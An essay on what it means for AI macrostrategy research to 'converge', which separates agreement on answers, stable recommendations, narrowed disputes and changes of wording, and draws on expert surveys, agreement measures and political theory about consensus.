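# What counts as convergence in AI macrostrategy

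## What AI macrostrategy asks, and four things "convergence" can mean

AI macrostrategy is research on which large-scale goals and actions would make the development of very capable AI go well. A macrostrategy researcher might ask whether licensing AI companies is desirable and what it would lead to, while a policy researcher might work out how to do it. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably only dozens of people do dedicated work of this kind on AI, and notes that they have no single agreed name for it. Definitions also vary a little. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, for example, ties the term to priorities at the present margin, meaning where the next dollar or hour of work should go.

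Many of the AI systems and political situations that these researchers theorize about do not exist yet, so, as 80,000 Hours points out, it is hard to check a conclusion against reality. This is one reason people care whether the field has converged, because without such checks they are tempted to treat agreement among informed people as proof of progress. But people use the word "converged" to mean several things.

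### Three of the field's questions

One question in AI macrostrategy is whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that somewhat slower progress would be better. Discussing computer hardware, he reasoned that faster computers would probably bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it by brute force without much understanding of what they were doing. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays a common objection, which the blogger Scott Alexander had written up, that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, and the competence and values of developers elsewhere would then decide the outcome. Bostrom himself mentioned another reason for doubt, which is that people might want to try their luck with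 AI as soon as possible if some other technology were about to wipe humanity out.

Another question is how far ahead the leading developer should be. Bostrom wanted a lead of many years, so that the leader could slow down near the end and add safety measures. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine broad views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. They found that a larger American lead over China looks less valuable under the views whose goal is to preserve an international balance of power.

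Researchers also disagree about what a world that had dealt with the danger would look like, and who would hold power in it.

### The basic terms

A *crucial consideration* is an idea or argument that would overturn the conclusions a person would otherwise reach about where to direct effort. Bostrom gives the example of a hiker who has carefully worked out a route and how much water to carry, then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier reasoning useless.

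Such considerations can come in series, each reversing the one before. Bostrom worked through the case of funding for nanotechnology:

- Fund it, because it promises better medicine and cleaner energy.
- Don't, because it could produce new weapons of mass destruction.
- Fund it after all, because otherwise irresponsible people will get there first.
- Don't, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money only shortens the time to prepare.
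- Push hard now, because serious preparation begins only once a big project does, and a project that starts early takes longer.
- Oppose it, because superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could remove the dangers of nanotechnology if it came first.
- Don't oppose it openly, because that would alienate the scientists whose help is needed.

He saw no reason to think the series ends there, and noted that the same template could apply to other technologies with large benefits and large dangers.

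This leads to *sign uncertainty*, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. It is worse than not knowing how much good an action does, because a funder can still support a project that might save ten lives or a thousand, but may do net harm by funding one whose sign is unknown. Bostrom's example is a secretary in a computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone some time. If the main long-run effect is to bring advanced AI slightly closer, this seemingly harmless improvement might have made the world worse in expectation.

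An *intermediate goal* is more specific than "reduce AI risk" and less specific than a single project. The definition comes from the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, for which the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of the field about 53 such goals in late 2022 and received 107 responses. The survey gives "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines" as a comparable goal in global health. Slowing AI development and strengthening outside testing of AI models are both intermediate goals.

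A *theory of victory* is a high-level plan for getting through the whole transition. Rethink Priorities asked respondents for the main plan they would propose for humanity to manage the technology and get lasting good outcomes. *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, sets a stricter standard. It requires an "endgame" in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI stays negligible for hundreds or thousands of years, and a plausible strategy for getting there. It discusses three candidates: an international moratorium on AI beyond some threshold; a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency with AI at its disposal, that has the power to enforce safety; and "defensive acceleration", which means developing defensive uses of AI faster than offensive ones.

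Slowing AI development shows how these terms relate. It is an intermediate goal that fits with a moratorium, but someone who hopes for defensive acceleration may worry that a general slowdown would also delay the defenses. The argument about developers elsewhere is a crucial consideration because accepting it could lead someone to see slowing as harmful rather than helpful. Anyone who can't decide whether to accept it faces sign uncertainty.

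### The missing consensus of 2021

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, reported "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals were even net-positive. He had spent hundreds of hours over the previous few years discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. He said they also disagreed on more basic questions: whether risk is lower with faster or slower AI progress, whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with roughly current methods, and how AI would most likely lead to catastrophe or to a very good future. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier.

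He attributed part of that decline to the field having more veterans than it used to, and so more views. If ten people agree and ten newcomers arrive with other opinions, consensus falls even though nobody has changed their mind.

The lack of clear goals made it hard for his team to find enough good projects to fund. Muehlhauser thought a funder could act without waiting for consensus, and he considered a few goals clearly worth pursuing, including certain lines of technical alignment research. But he took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were hard to resolve. One reader countered that hardly anyone had seriously tried to resolve them, and proposed equipping the people with influence over AI governance to make good decisions when it counts, a goal that seemed hard to oppose. Muehlhauser replied that even goals like this one lacked consensus, though in some cases the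 objection was that they would matter little rather than do harm. He added that a fair amount of unpublished work on such questions existed, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean toward its conclusions.

All this is one well-placed person's impression, without a count of who believed what, but later interviews point the same way. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found the field more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

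### Clarity, consensus and coherence

In 2022 Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, asked whether consensus was really what the field lacked. He distinguished three things that it might need:

- *Strategic clarity* is a sensible and well-grounded theory of change, with a detailed model of both the technology and the policy world, that yields a clear roadmap for near-term or intermediate action.
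- *Strategic consensus* means that almost everyone in the community shares the same roadmap.
- *Strategic coherence* means that the actions of different people or groups do not catastrophically interfere with one another or erode one another's effects.

A field can have some of these without the others. Five groups could each have a well-developed plan and disagree about whose is best, yet not interfere with one another. Maas held that the field needs at least one account of the world clear enough to act on. He left open whether it also needs consensus, or could do as well or better with coherence alone.

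His terms describe a field at one moment, whereas convergence is a change over time. His "strategic consensus" also covers both beliefs and plans, which can change separately. Two researchers may follow the same plan for opposite reasons, or share a belief but make different plans based on it.

### Four kinds of convergence

A claim that AI macrostrategy has converged can mean any of the following:

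- **Agreement on answers:** a growing share of researchers give the same answer to the same question.
- **Stable recommendation:** the advised action stays the same across people, or over time, although beliefs differ or change.
- **Narrowed dispute:** people still disagree, but they agree on which clear questions the disagreement turns on.
- **Change of wording:** terms or framing change while beliefs and recommendations do not.

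One question in AI macrostrategy is whether development of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI, should slow down. As of late 2026, whether the field has converged on an answer depends on which of these meanings of "convergence" the speaker has in mind.

If the claim is that opinions are converging, it is probably true to some extent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results seem to show growing agreement, but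 they are not directly comparable, because respondents in 2023 were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about developers elsewhere. Both surveys also covered AI researchers in general, not the few dozen people working on macrostrategy.

Advice is a separate question, because a person can think slower AI development would be better without recommending that anyone try to slow it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both favored a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. In September, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that several leading executives favored a coordinated slowdown, while other tech leaders resented the suggestion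 that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. So there is no stable recommendation to slow down. Better cybersecurity at AI developers comes closer to being one, since people who want to stop the race and people who want to win it can both recommend it. Delaney and colleagues judged it desirable under almost all of their nine strategic visions.

The dispute may have narrowed a little. In the comments on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 forum post about how to respond to the race to superintelligence, one commenter listed points on which the two sides kept rehashing the same arguments, such as how hard it is to build an AI that accepts correction and how likely a sudden runaway jump in capability is. The commenter also raised the possibility that a long pause would become unstable. These questions are clearer than "should AI slow down?", and a person's answers to them could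 well change that person's view. But the dispute has narrowed only if both sides accept the list, and this one was a single commenter's proposal. Another participant in the thread thought the larger problem was powerful people who did not sincerely hold either position.

The post is also an example of a change in wording. It replied to Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), which had divided that community into a camp that wants to race to superintelligence "safely" and a camp that does not want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* replaced the camps with two plans, one to stop the race through international coordination and one to make the transition go well even if the race continues, and said the plans were not opposed. It also argued that people working on the second plan should usually support the first. But the new labels alone did not change anyone's estimate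 of the danger, and one commenter objected that the trade-off between stopping and racing remained. A reader who compared only the vocabulary could still conclude that two hostile camps had become partners. New vocabulary is common in this area. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms, found that the field tends to produce many concepts with competing definitions.

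## Agreement on answers among researchers

To check whether researchers increasingly give the same answer, one has to specify the question, the period, and the group of researchers. The philosopher David Chalmers (2015), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, gives a definition that covers the first two and carries over easily to AI macrostrategy. He defines collective convergence on an answer as the increase in agreement on that answer from the start of a period to its end. If nobody has specified an answer in advance, he uses the dominant answer at the end. He counts only questions that people in the field considered big at the start.

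That last condition matters because disagreement is part of what makes a question big. Once a field settles a question, people stop arguing about it and it drops off the list. Suppose a field had ten big questions in 2015, has since settled six of them, and has taken up six new ones that nobody agrees on. Someone who surveys opinion on the ten big questions of 2025 will find disagreement on all ten and may conclude that the field never gets anywhere. Someone who goes back to the 2015 list will find six settled. (The older list has a milder bias the other way. Questions that got onto it by being unusually contested have more room to become less contested than more, so one should expect a small rise in agreement even in a field that is learning nothing.)

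Chalmers argued that philosophers have converged on true answers to their big questions much less than researchers in the hard sciences have over the same period. Part of his evidence was the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, in which about 47% of roughly 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments answered thirty questions. Only one view, realism about the external world, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the most popular view had less than 60%. But a single survey shows agreement at only one moment, and Chalmers acknowledged that a proper test would need similar surveys from 1909, 1809 and so on. In their place, he used two old lists of problems. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set out in 1900 and partly solved another seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912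 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, and had come close on almost none.

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar disputes this picture, as Dellsén, Lawler and Norton describe in *Thinking about Progress*. He argues that old questions often get settled and their names pass to new questions. In his view, philosophers widely agree about the mind-body problem that Descartes posed, and today they dispute a successor with the same name. So even a researcher who works from the old list has to check that the words still refer to the same question.

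The disputed questions in AI macrostrategy that Muehlhauser listed in 2021 would make a sensible starting list, but the list has no counts of researchers' answers, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring change. The Rethink Priorities survey of late 2022 has such counts for its 53 intermediate goals, and someone who repeated it could measure whether agreement had changed.

### A simple measure

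Chalmers left open which measure of agreement is best. A simple one is the chance that two researchers, picked at random, give the same answer. If a share s₁ of the field gives the first answer, s₂ the second, and so on, then

agreement = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

because both picks land on the first answer with probability s₁ × s₁, on the second with probability s₂ × s₂, and so on. (This allows for picking the same person twice, which makes a noticeable difference only in small groups.) In the PhilPapers data, the question about the external world scores about 0.68 and the question of which broad theory of ethics is right scores about 0.26, if "other" counts as a single answer.

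The lowest possible score is 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four, so scores are hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options. Chalmers mentions a measure that is better suited to such comparisons, Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed across all pairs of respondents and all questions, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

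The simple formula also ignores which answer is more popular. Suppose a field goes from 80% "yes" and 20% "no" to 20% "yes" and 80% "no". The score is 0.68 both times, but by Chalmers's definition the field has converged a great deal on "no", from 20% agreement to 80%. One observer could correctly say that the field had converged, and another that it was as divided as before. Publishing the shares along with any score is safer.

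Many questions in AI macrostrategy ask for a probability, and then the formula breaks down, because it treats 10% and 11% as just as much of a disagreement as 10% and 90%. The remedy is to measure how far apart the answers are. Take the average gap between the estimates of two randomly chosen researchers and subtract it from 1:

agreement = 1 − average of |pᵢ − pⱼ|

If everyone answers either 0 or 1, the new formula gives the same result as the old one. If five researchers say 10% and five say 30%, the old formula gives 0.5 and the new one gives 0.9. Krippendorff's alpha also weights each disagreement by the distance between the answers. Economists often use the standard deviation of the forecasts instead, as in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025).

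Gaps in percentage points can mislead when probabilities are small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The gap is only about 20 points, but the first estimate is more than 160 times the second. Comparing the logarithms of the odds makes more sense for risks like this.

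Disagreement is also easy to confuse with uncertainty. If every researcher gives a claim a 50% probability, they agree completely but are all very uncertain whether it is true. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a large set of expert forecasts about AI. Roughly half of the total variation came from each person's own uncertainty, and the rest came from disagreement between people.

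### When people join or leave

Measured agreement among researchers can change even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if ten researchers split 8 to 2 on whether slower AI progress would be safer, and ten newcomers who split 4 to 6 join them, the majority falls from 80% to 60%.

| Who is in the field | Yes | No | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| After ten newcomers arrive | 12 | 8 | 0.52 |
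| After six of the "no" side leave | 12 | 2 | 0.76 |

Agreement falls from 0.68 to 0.52, although none of the ten original researchers has changed their views. Muehlhauser had this effect in mind in his remark about veterans. His remark is compatible with either everyone or no one in the field learning.

The last row shows the reverse case, in which six of the eight people who say "no" leave for other work. Agreement rises to 0.76, which an outsider might take for a growing consensus. Something similar can happen if people with certain views never join. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. A commenter pointed out that people who expect very capable AI to be far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that many people who worry about AI's present-day harms call themselves AI ethicists and would be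 unlikely to attend.

One solution is to question the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) does this with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), suggests that this may help to distinguish real changes of opinion from noise.

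The first repeated question appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In mid-2025 and again about nine months later, panelists estimated how likely AI was to reach various levels of importance by 2040. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose top choice was "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. This is convergence in Chalmers's sense, and it can't be explained by new experts joining the panel. The superforecasters are harder to classify because they moved toward the experts' answer but agreed with each other only slightly more than before. Their most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025, with 38%, and "technology of the century" in 2026, with 43%.

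A fixed panel is also limited, because it excludes people who joined the field later. It is still the better way for a funder to learn whether arguments are changing minds, but newcomers' opinions also matter for predicting whether grantees will agree with one another next year.

### How far AI experts agree now

Recent surveys give very different impressions depending on who counts as an expert. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, so agreeing that researchers should be concerned evidently doesn't commit someone to a strong view of the risks.

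The groups in Field's sample also differed widely. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of respondents, so their average comes from roughly ten people. Still, the difference is large, and a sample with more safety researchers would probably have shown much less support for the statement.

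The respondents at the 2026 summit are closer to the people who do macrostrategy research, and they disagreed widely about the size of the risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and all the answers from 5% to 95%. Some of this spread may come from different readings of "disempowerment". They agreed more about timing. Asked for the year by which there is a 50% chance that AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, they gave a median of 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

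Respondents agreed most on where the field should put more effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for work on the danger that people use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. By the formula above, two respondents chosen at random would match on "more" versus "not more" about 60% of the time. The average answer about takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, was close to "no change", but respondents were divided. Those who expected very capable AI by 2032 leaned toward more resources, and those who expected it later leaned toward fewer.

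The LEAP experts, who come from a broader range of fields, gave a median year of 2050 for a somewhat different definition of human-level AI. The two dates aren't directly comparable, but the 17-year gap suggests that close agreement within one group may partly reflect who gets into it.

LEAP also has some evidence on whether faster progress is more dangerous, one of Muehlhauser's disputed questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. This is the clearest sign of agreement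 on a macrostrategy question in these surveys, though the institute doesn't report how many people made the argument. Agreement that faster progress is riskier also doesn't settle whether a campaign to slow AI would work, and the worry about developers elsewhere is an objection to such a campaign.

Agreement can also depend on how much a question leaves unspecified. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that economists' all-things-considered forecasts clustered fairly tightly, but the range of plausible outcomes widened when they had to assume rapid AI progress. One likely reason is that an all-things-considered forecast averages over several scenarios, most of them undramatic, which hides disagreement about the dramatic one. The paper also found that differences between groups such as economists, AI company employees and policy researchers were smaller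 than differences within them. Field found a different pattern for catastrophic risk, so who counts as an expert may matter less when the topic is economic growth.

A precise average also does not show that experts agree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study estimated the average. With enough experts, individual answers could range from 1% to 90% and still produce that interval.

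None of these studies surveyed the same macrostrategy researchers on the same strategic question at two dates. They show some agreement in 2025 and 2026, but they can't show whether the field has converged on answers since 2021.

### When agreement is evidence

A field can converge on a false answer. Chalmers's thesis is therefore about convergence *to the truth*, and he needed a separate premise to infer that thesis from his data on agreement.

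In spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public on the LEAP panel predicted the longest software task that the best AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their medians were similar, at 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, the shared forecast was probably too low.

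The classic account of when agreement points to the truth is a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and that each person judges independently and has a better than even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

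In *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, Smith (2024) argues that for many philosophical questions we lack good reason to think philosophers are right more often than chance. People tend to look for, produce and favor evidence that supports what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two fictitious studies, and each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Intelligence seems to offer little protection against this bias. A philosopher who starts out with a strong conviction will therefore tend to keep it, and whether the group is right more often than chance depends on how many of its members happened to start out right, which nobody can check without already knowing the answer. Smith concludes that agreement on such questions gives no reason to believe the agreed view.

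One objection is that scientists are just as biased as philosophers, so the argument would also discredit agreement in science. Smith replies that scientists mostly agree on what counts as evidence and can often collect data that settle a question regardless of what anyone hoped. Philosophers disagree even about what counts as evidence, which leaves more room for bias.

AI macrostrategy seems to fall somewhere in between. Some of its questions have results that everyone can look up, such as how long a task AI can complete by December. Whether a slowdown would do more good than harm is closer to Smith's worst case, because the question is broad, many people have strong views on it before they study it, and no experiment will settle it soon. Smith notes that philosophers do sometimes abandon views they had defended for years, though rarely, because bias works against it. On such questions,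 then, agreement among ten researchers who gave up their earlier convictions seems to be better evidence than agreement among ten recruits who already held the view when they arrived.

Deference threatens independence. If 99 people in a group of 100 believe something only because the hundredth does, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that one person's opinion. Milder influence does less harm, because people can read one another's arguments and still judge for themselves. Smith cites work showing that opinion leaders whom others follow only partly have the same effect as making the group smaller. Saeri and colleagues tried to get the benefits of sharing arguments without the pressure to conform by showing their experts one another's ratings and reasons anonymously between rounds. One commenter on the summit survey objected that the organizers had invited people partly for their views,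 recommended memos by prominent figures who wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, and then polled the attendees on that topic. An organizer replied that the effect was real but smaller than this implied, since attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention and many people had probably answered before reading them. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) describes an extreme case of dependence, in which a language model made economic forecasts under many different personas. The forecasts were almost identical, with a spread about a hundred times smaller than that of human forecasters, but they were often only about as accurate as the human ones.

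People may also agree because a question is easy. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) tested whether disagreement within a panel of AI advisers predicted how wrong their price forecasts would be. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisers disagreed least and 21.1 in the quarter where they disagreed most, but a forecast of no change had nearly the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2. The advisers agreed most when prices were about to move little, and their forecasts in those cases were no better than assuming no change. The same may be true of human experts, so a fair test of their consensus would compare it with a crude forecast on the same questions.

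If agreement is weak evidence of truth, a lack of agreement may be weak evidence of failure. Dellsén and colleagues describe an argument by the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who compares philosophy to a search for a gold coin in a haystack. Once one person finds the coin, "we" have found it, whatever the others believe. Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, argues instead that philosophy's main goal is to understand its problems, and that people can make progress on this without agreeing on the answers. Chalmers accepts that understanding is valuable, but thinks a community whose experts seriously disagree doesn't collectively know the answer. This matters in practice for AI macrostrategy, because even if one researcher already knows whether slowing AI would help, a funder who hears conflicting answers from twenty researchers still has to work out which of them is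 right.

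## Recommendations that stay the same while beliefs differ

A field can have a stable recommendation while its researchers disagree about the underlying questions. Advice depends on more than beliefs, and even large disagreements may not change what anyone should do. For example, twenty researchers may give a funder conflicting answers about whether slowing AI would help, but all give the same advice about what to fund next.

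### Values, beliefs and options

The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, break a policy preference down into its parts. A person has values, which settle what counts as a good result, and beliefs about the effects each policy would have. Together these lead the person to rank the available options. People can agree on any of these parts without agreeing on the others, which gives three simple types of consensus:

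- *Normative consensus* is agreement on which values should come first.
- *Epistemic consensus* is agreement on what effects a policy would have.
- *Preference consensus* is agreement on which policy to choose.

(Each type also has a "meta" version, in which people accept one another's values or beliefs as legitimate without sharing them.)

Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. It officially serves an isolated community, but most of its users are tourists. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe three groups with different views on its future:

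| Group | What matters most | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It benefits the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It benefits the environment | Keep it |

The Optimists' belief is less strange than it looks, because they think tourism could make the region better known and make more people care about protecting it.

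Pragmatists and Optimists both favor the road, but for different reasons. Optimists and Preservationists both put the environment first but want opposite things, because they disagree about what the road does. So we can't infer shared advice from a shared value, or the reverse. The table also suggests that the alliance in favor of the road could end if new evidence persuaded the Optimists that tourists damage the forest more than they help it. The Optimists would probably switch to closing the road, but the same evidence might not change the Pragmatists' position.

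Niemeyer also ran a citizens' jury about the road. Twelve people deliberated about five options, ranging from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road. Deliberation had made the jurors more doubtful that the road gave the community useful access, and more inclined to believe that leaving it open would bring further development into the rainforest. Here the preferred policy changed along with beliefs about its effects, although twelve people are too few to show how often deliberation does this.

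Someone who worries about jobs and someone who worries about human extinction might both want slower AI development. Two people who care above all about preventing extinction might disagree about slowing down, because one of them expects a slowdown to put less careful developers in the lead.

### When a difference in belief changes the advice

Suppose a funder has to choose between two actions, and the result depends on which of two worlds we live in. Action A might be paying for outside tests of AI models, and action B a campaign to slow AI development in one country. In the first world other countries would follow that country's example, and in the second they would race ahead. The numbers are invented:

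- A is worth 2 in either world.
- B is worth 10 in the first world and −6 in the second.

If p is the probability that we live in the first world, then

expected value of B = 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

which is more than 2 only if p is more than 50%.

| Probability of the first world | Value of A | Expected value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | −4.4 | A |
| 40% | 2 | 0.4 | A |
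| 48% | 2 | 1.68 | A |
| 52% | 2 | 2.32 | B |

People give the same advice when their probability estimates fall on the same side of the threshold for changing it, even if the estimates are far apart. If the threshold is 50%, for example, people at 10% and 40% give the same advice despite disagreeing by 30 percentage points, while people at 48% and 52% give opposite advice despite disagreeing by only 4.

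A recommendation is stable if the same action is best for every credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) in the range that people hold. This is easy to check when there are two possible worlds and everyone shares the same values, because each action's expected value changes in a straight line as the credence in one world changes. If an action is best for both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic person, it is therefore best for everyone in between.

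People may not share values. Someone who considers the loss in the second world twice as bad would put it at −12, and would choose B only if they thought the first world was more than about 64% likely. Two people who both think the first world is 60% likely could agree on all the facts and still recommend different actions.

Agreement on what to do also depends on the available options. Suppose someone finds an action C that is worth 5 in either world. B is now best only above about 69%, so the people at 48% and 52% both switch to C, though neither has learned anything about which world we live in. Professional mediators look for such options. As Dryzek and Niemeyer describe it, they aim for an outcome that responds to both sides' concerns better than a bargained compromise would. It need not be anyone's first choice, as long as each side prefers it to what would happen without an agreement.

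In this example, a recommendation can also be stable over time without being stable across people, and stable across people without being stable over time. If half of a field is at 20% and the other half at 80%, and nobody moves for ten years, each person's advice stays the same, but the field never agrees on what to do. If everyone is at 48% one year and 52% the next, people agree with each other at both times, but the field's advice reverses. If everyone moves from 10% to 40%, the recommendation is stable in both senses, even though the field now considers the first world four times as likely. Anyone who claims that "the recommendation has held steady" should therefore specify whether they are comparing people or dates.

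People near the threshold can disagree loudly even when the choice matters little to them. The person at 48% who goes along with B gives up only 0.32 in expected value by their own estimate, as does the person at 52% who goes along with A. Further research can still be worthwhile when the recommendation is stable, and people who agree on the recommendation should sometimes disagree about how much to spend on that research. The people at 40% and 10% both choose A. For the person at 40%, finding out for certain which world we live in would raise the expected value of the best choice from 2 to 5.2, because there is a 40% chance of learning that B is worth 10. For the person at 10%, the same discovery would raise it only to 2.8.

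### Agreeing on the action but not the reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, his 1994 Tanner Lectures, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes how courts function although judges disagree about basic principles. Judges often agree on the result of a case, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In one of his examples, some people support protecting endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant or animal might yield a medicine. The Pragmatists and Optimists of the Bloomfield Track have an agreement of this kind.

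Judges have reason to work like this, since they have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must keep working with. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein notes that people in a legal dispute who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Two judges with incompatible theories of punishment can agree that the speed limit is 60 and that the defendant was driving faster than that.

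He also describes the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what those words meant. The difference matters in AI macrostrategy because a funder can pay for a specific action that researchers agree on, but wouldn't know what to do if researchers agreed only that AI development should be "responsible".

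Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed incompletely theorized agreements as a way for two groups in AI policy to work together. One group focuses on harms that AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, and the other on the dangers of much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas thought such agreements suit situations where people can't expect to resolve the underlying disagreement soon and some practical problem is urgent. They suggested four areas:

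- norms for publishing AI research that people could misuse
- international regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate from AI-enabled disinformation
- protection of people's political autonomy from surveillance and manipulation.

One group might worry about companies that steer their users' behavior today, and another about one generation someday using technology to lock in its values forever. Both could support rules that make the owners of such technology accountable.

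Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that unity helps a community gain influence. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s remained in close agreement on concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled publicly in 2003, which may have reduced their influence. The cases are suggestive, but the paper has only three, and many other things could explain why one community had more influence than another. The four areas are also ones where Stix and Maas expected agreement to be possible, without having asked the two groups.

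### Hard cases

One objection is that such an agreement lasts only until a case comes up in which the different reasons lead to different recommendations. Suppose a developer wants to build on the last habitat of a beetle that plays no important part in its ecosystem and has no medical use. People who believe in obligations to nature will still want to protect it, but people who supported protecting endangered species for their ecological or medical value will no longer have a reason to.

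Dryzek and Niemeyer relay a similar point from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about religious toleration. Christians, followers of Kant and followers of John Stuart Mill may all endorse it for different reasons, but they end up with somewhat different kinds of toleration. The differences matter precisely when people need the principle to settle a dispute.

In the two-action example, a hard case is a new decision whose threshold falls inside the range of people's beliefs. Suppose the people at 10% and 40%, who agreed on A, now consider a milder campaign worth 14 in the first world and −2 in the second. It beats A whenever the first world is more than 25% likely, so the person at 40% supports it and the person at 10% doesn't. They disagree even though neither has changed their beliefs, because their earlier agreement, though real, applied only to the earlier choice.

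Mediators reply that, in their experience, agreements without shared principles do last. Dryzek and Niemeyer report this reply, but add that such agreements take hard work from the participants and the mediator, and that one shouldn't expect them in ordinary politics. The reply may therefore offer little reassurance about AI policy, where people often infer agreement because two groups happen to support the same measure.

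Stix and Maas themselves warn that policy agreements between groups with different beliefs could be brittle if AI changes quickly, because nobody has worked out in advance where the agreement ends. They regard such agreements as a stopgap, and add that settling on policy X too early could cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer policy Y.

### Opposite forecasts, similar measures

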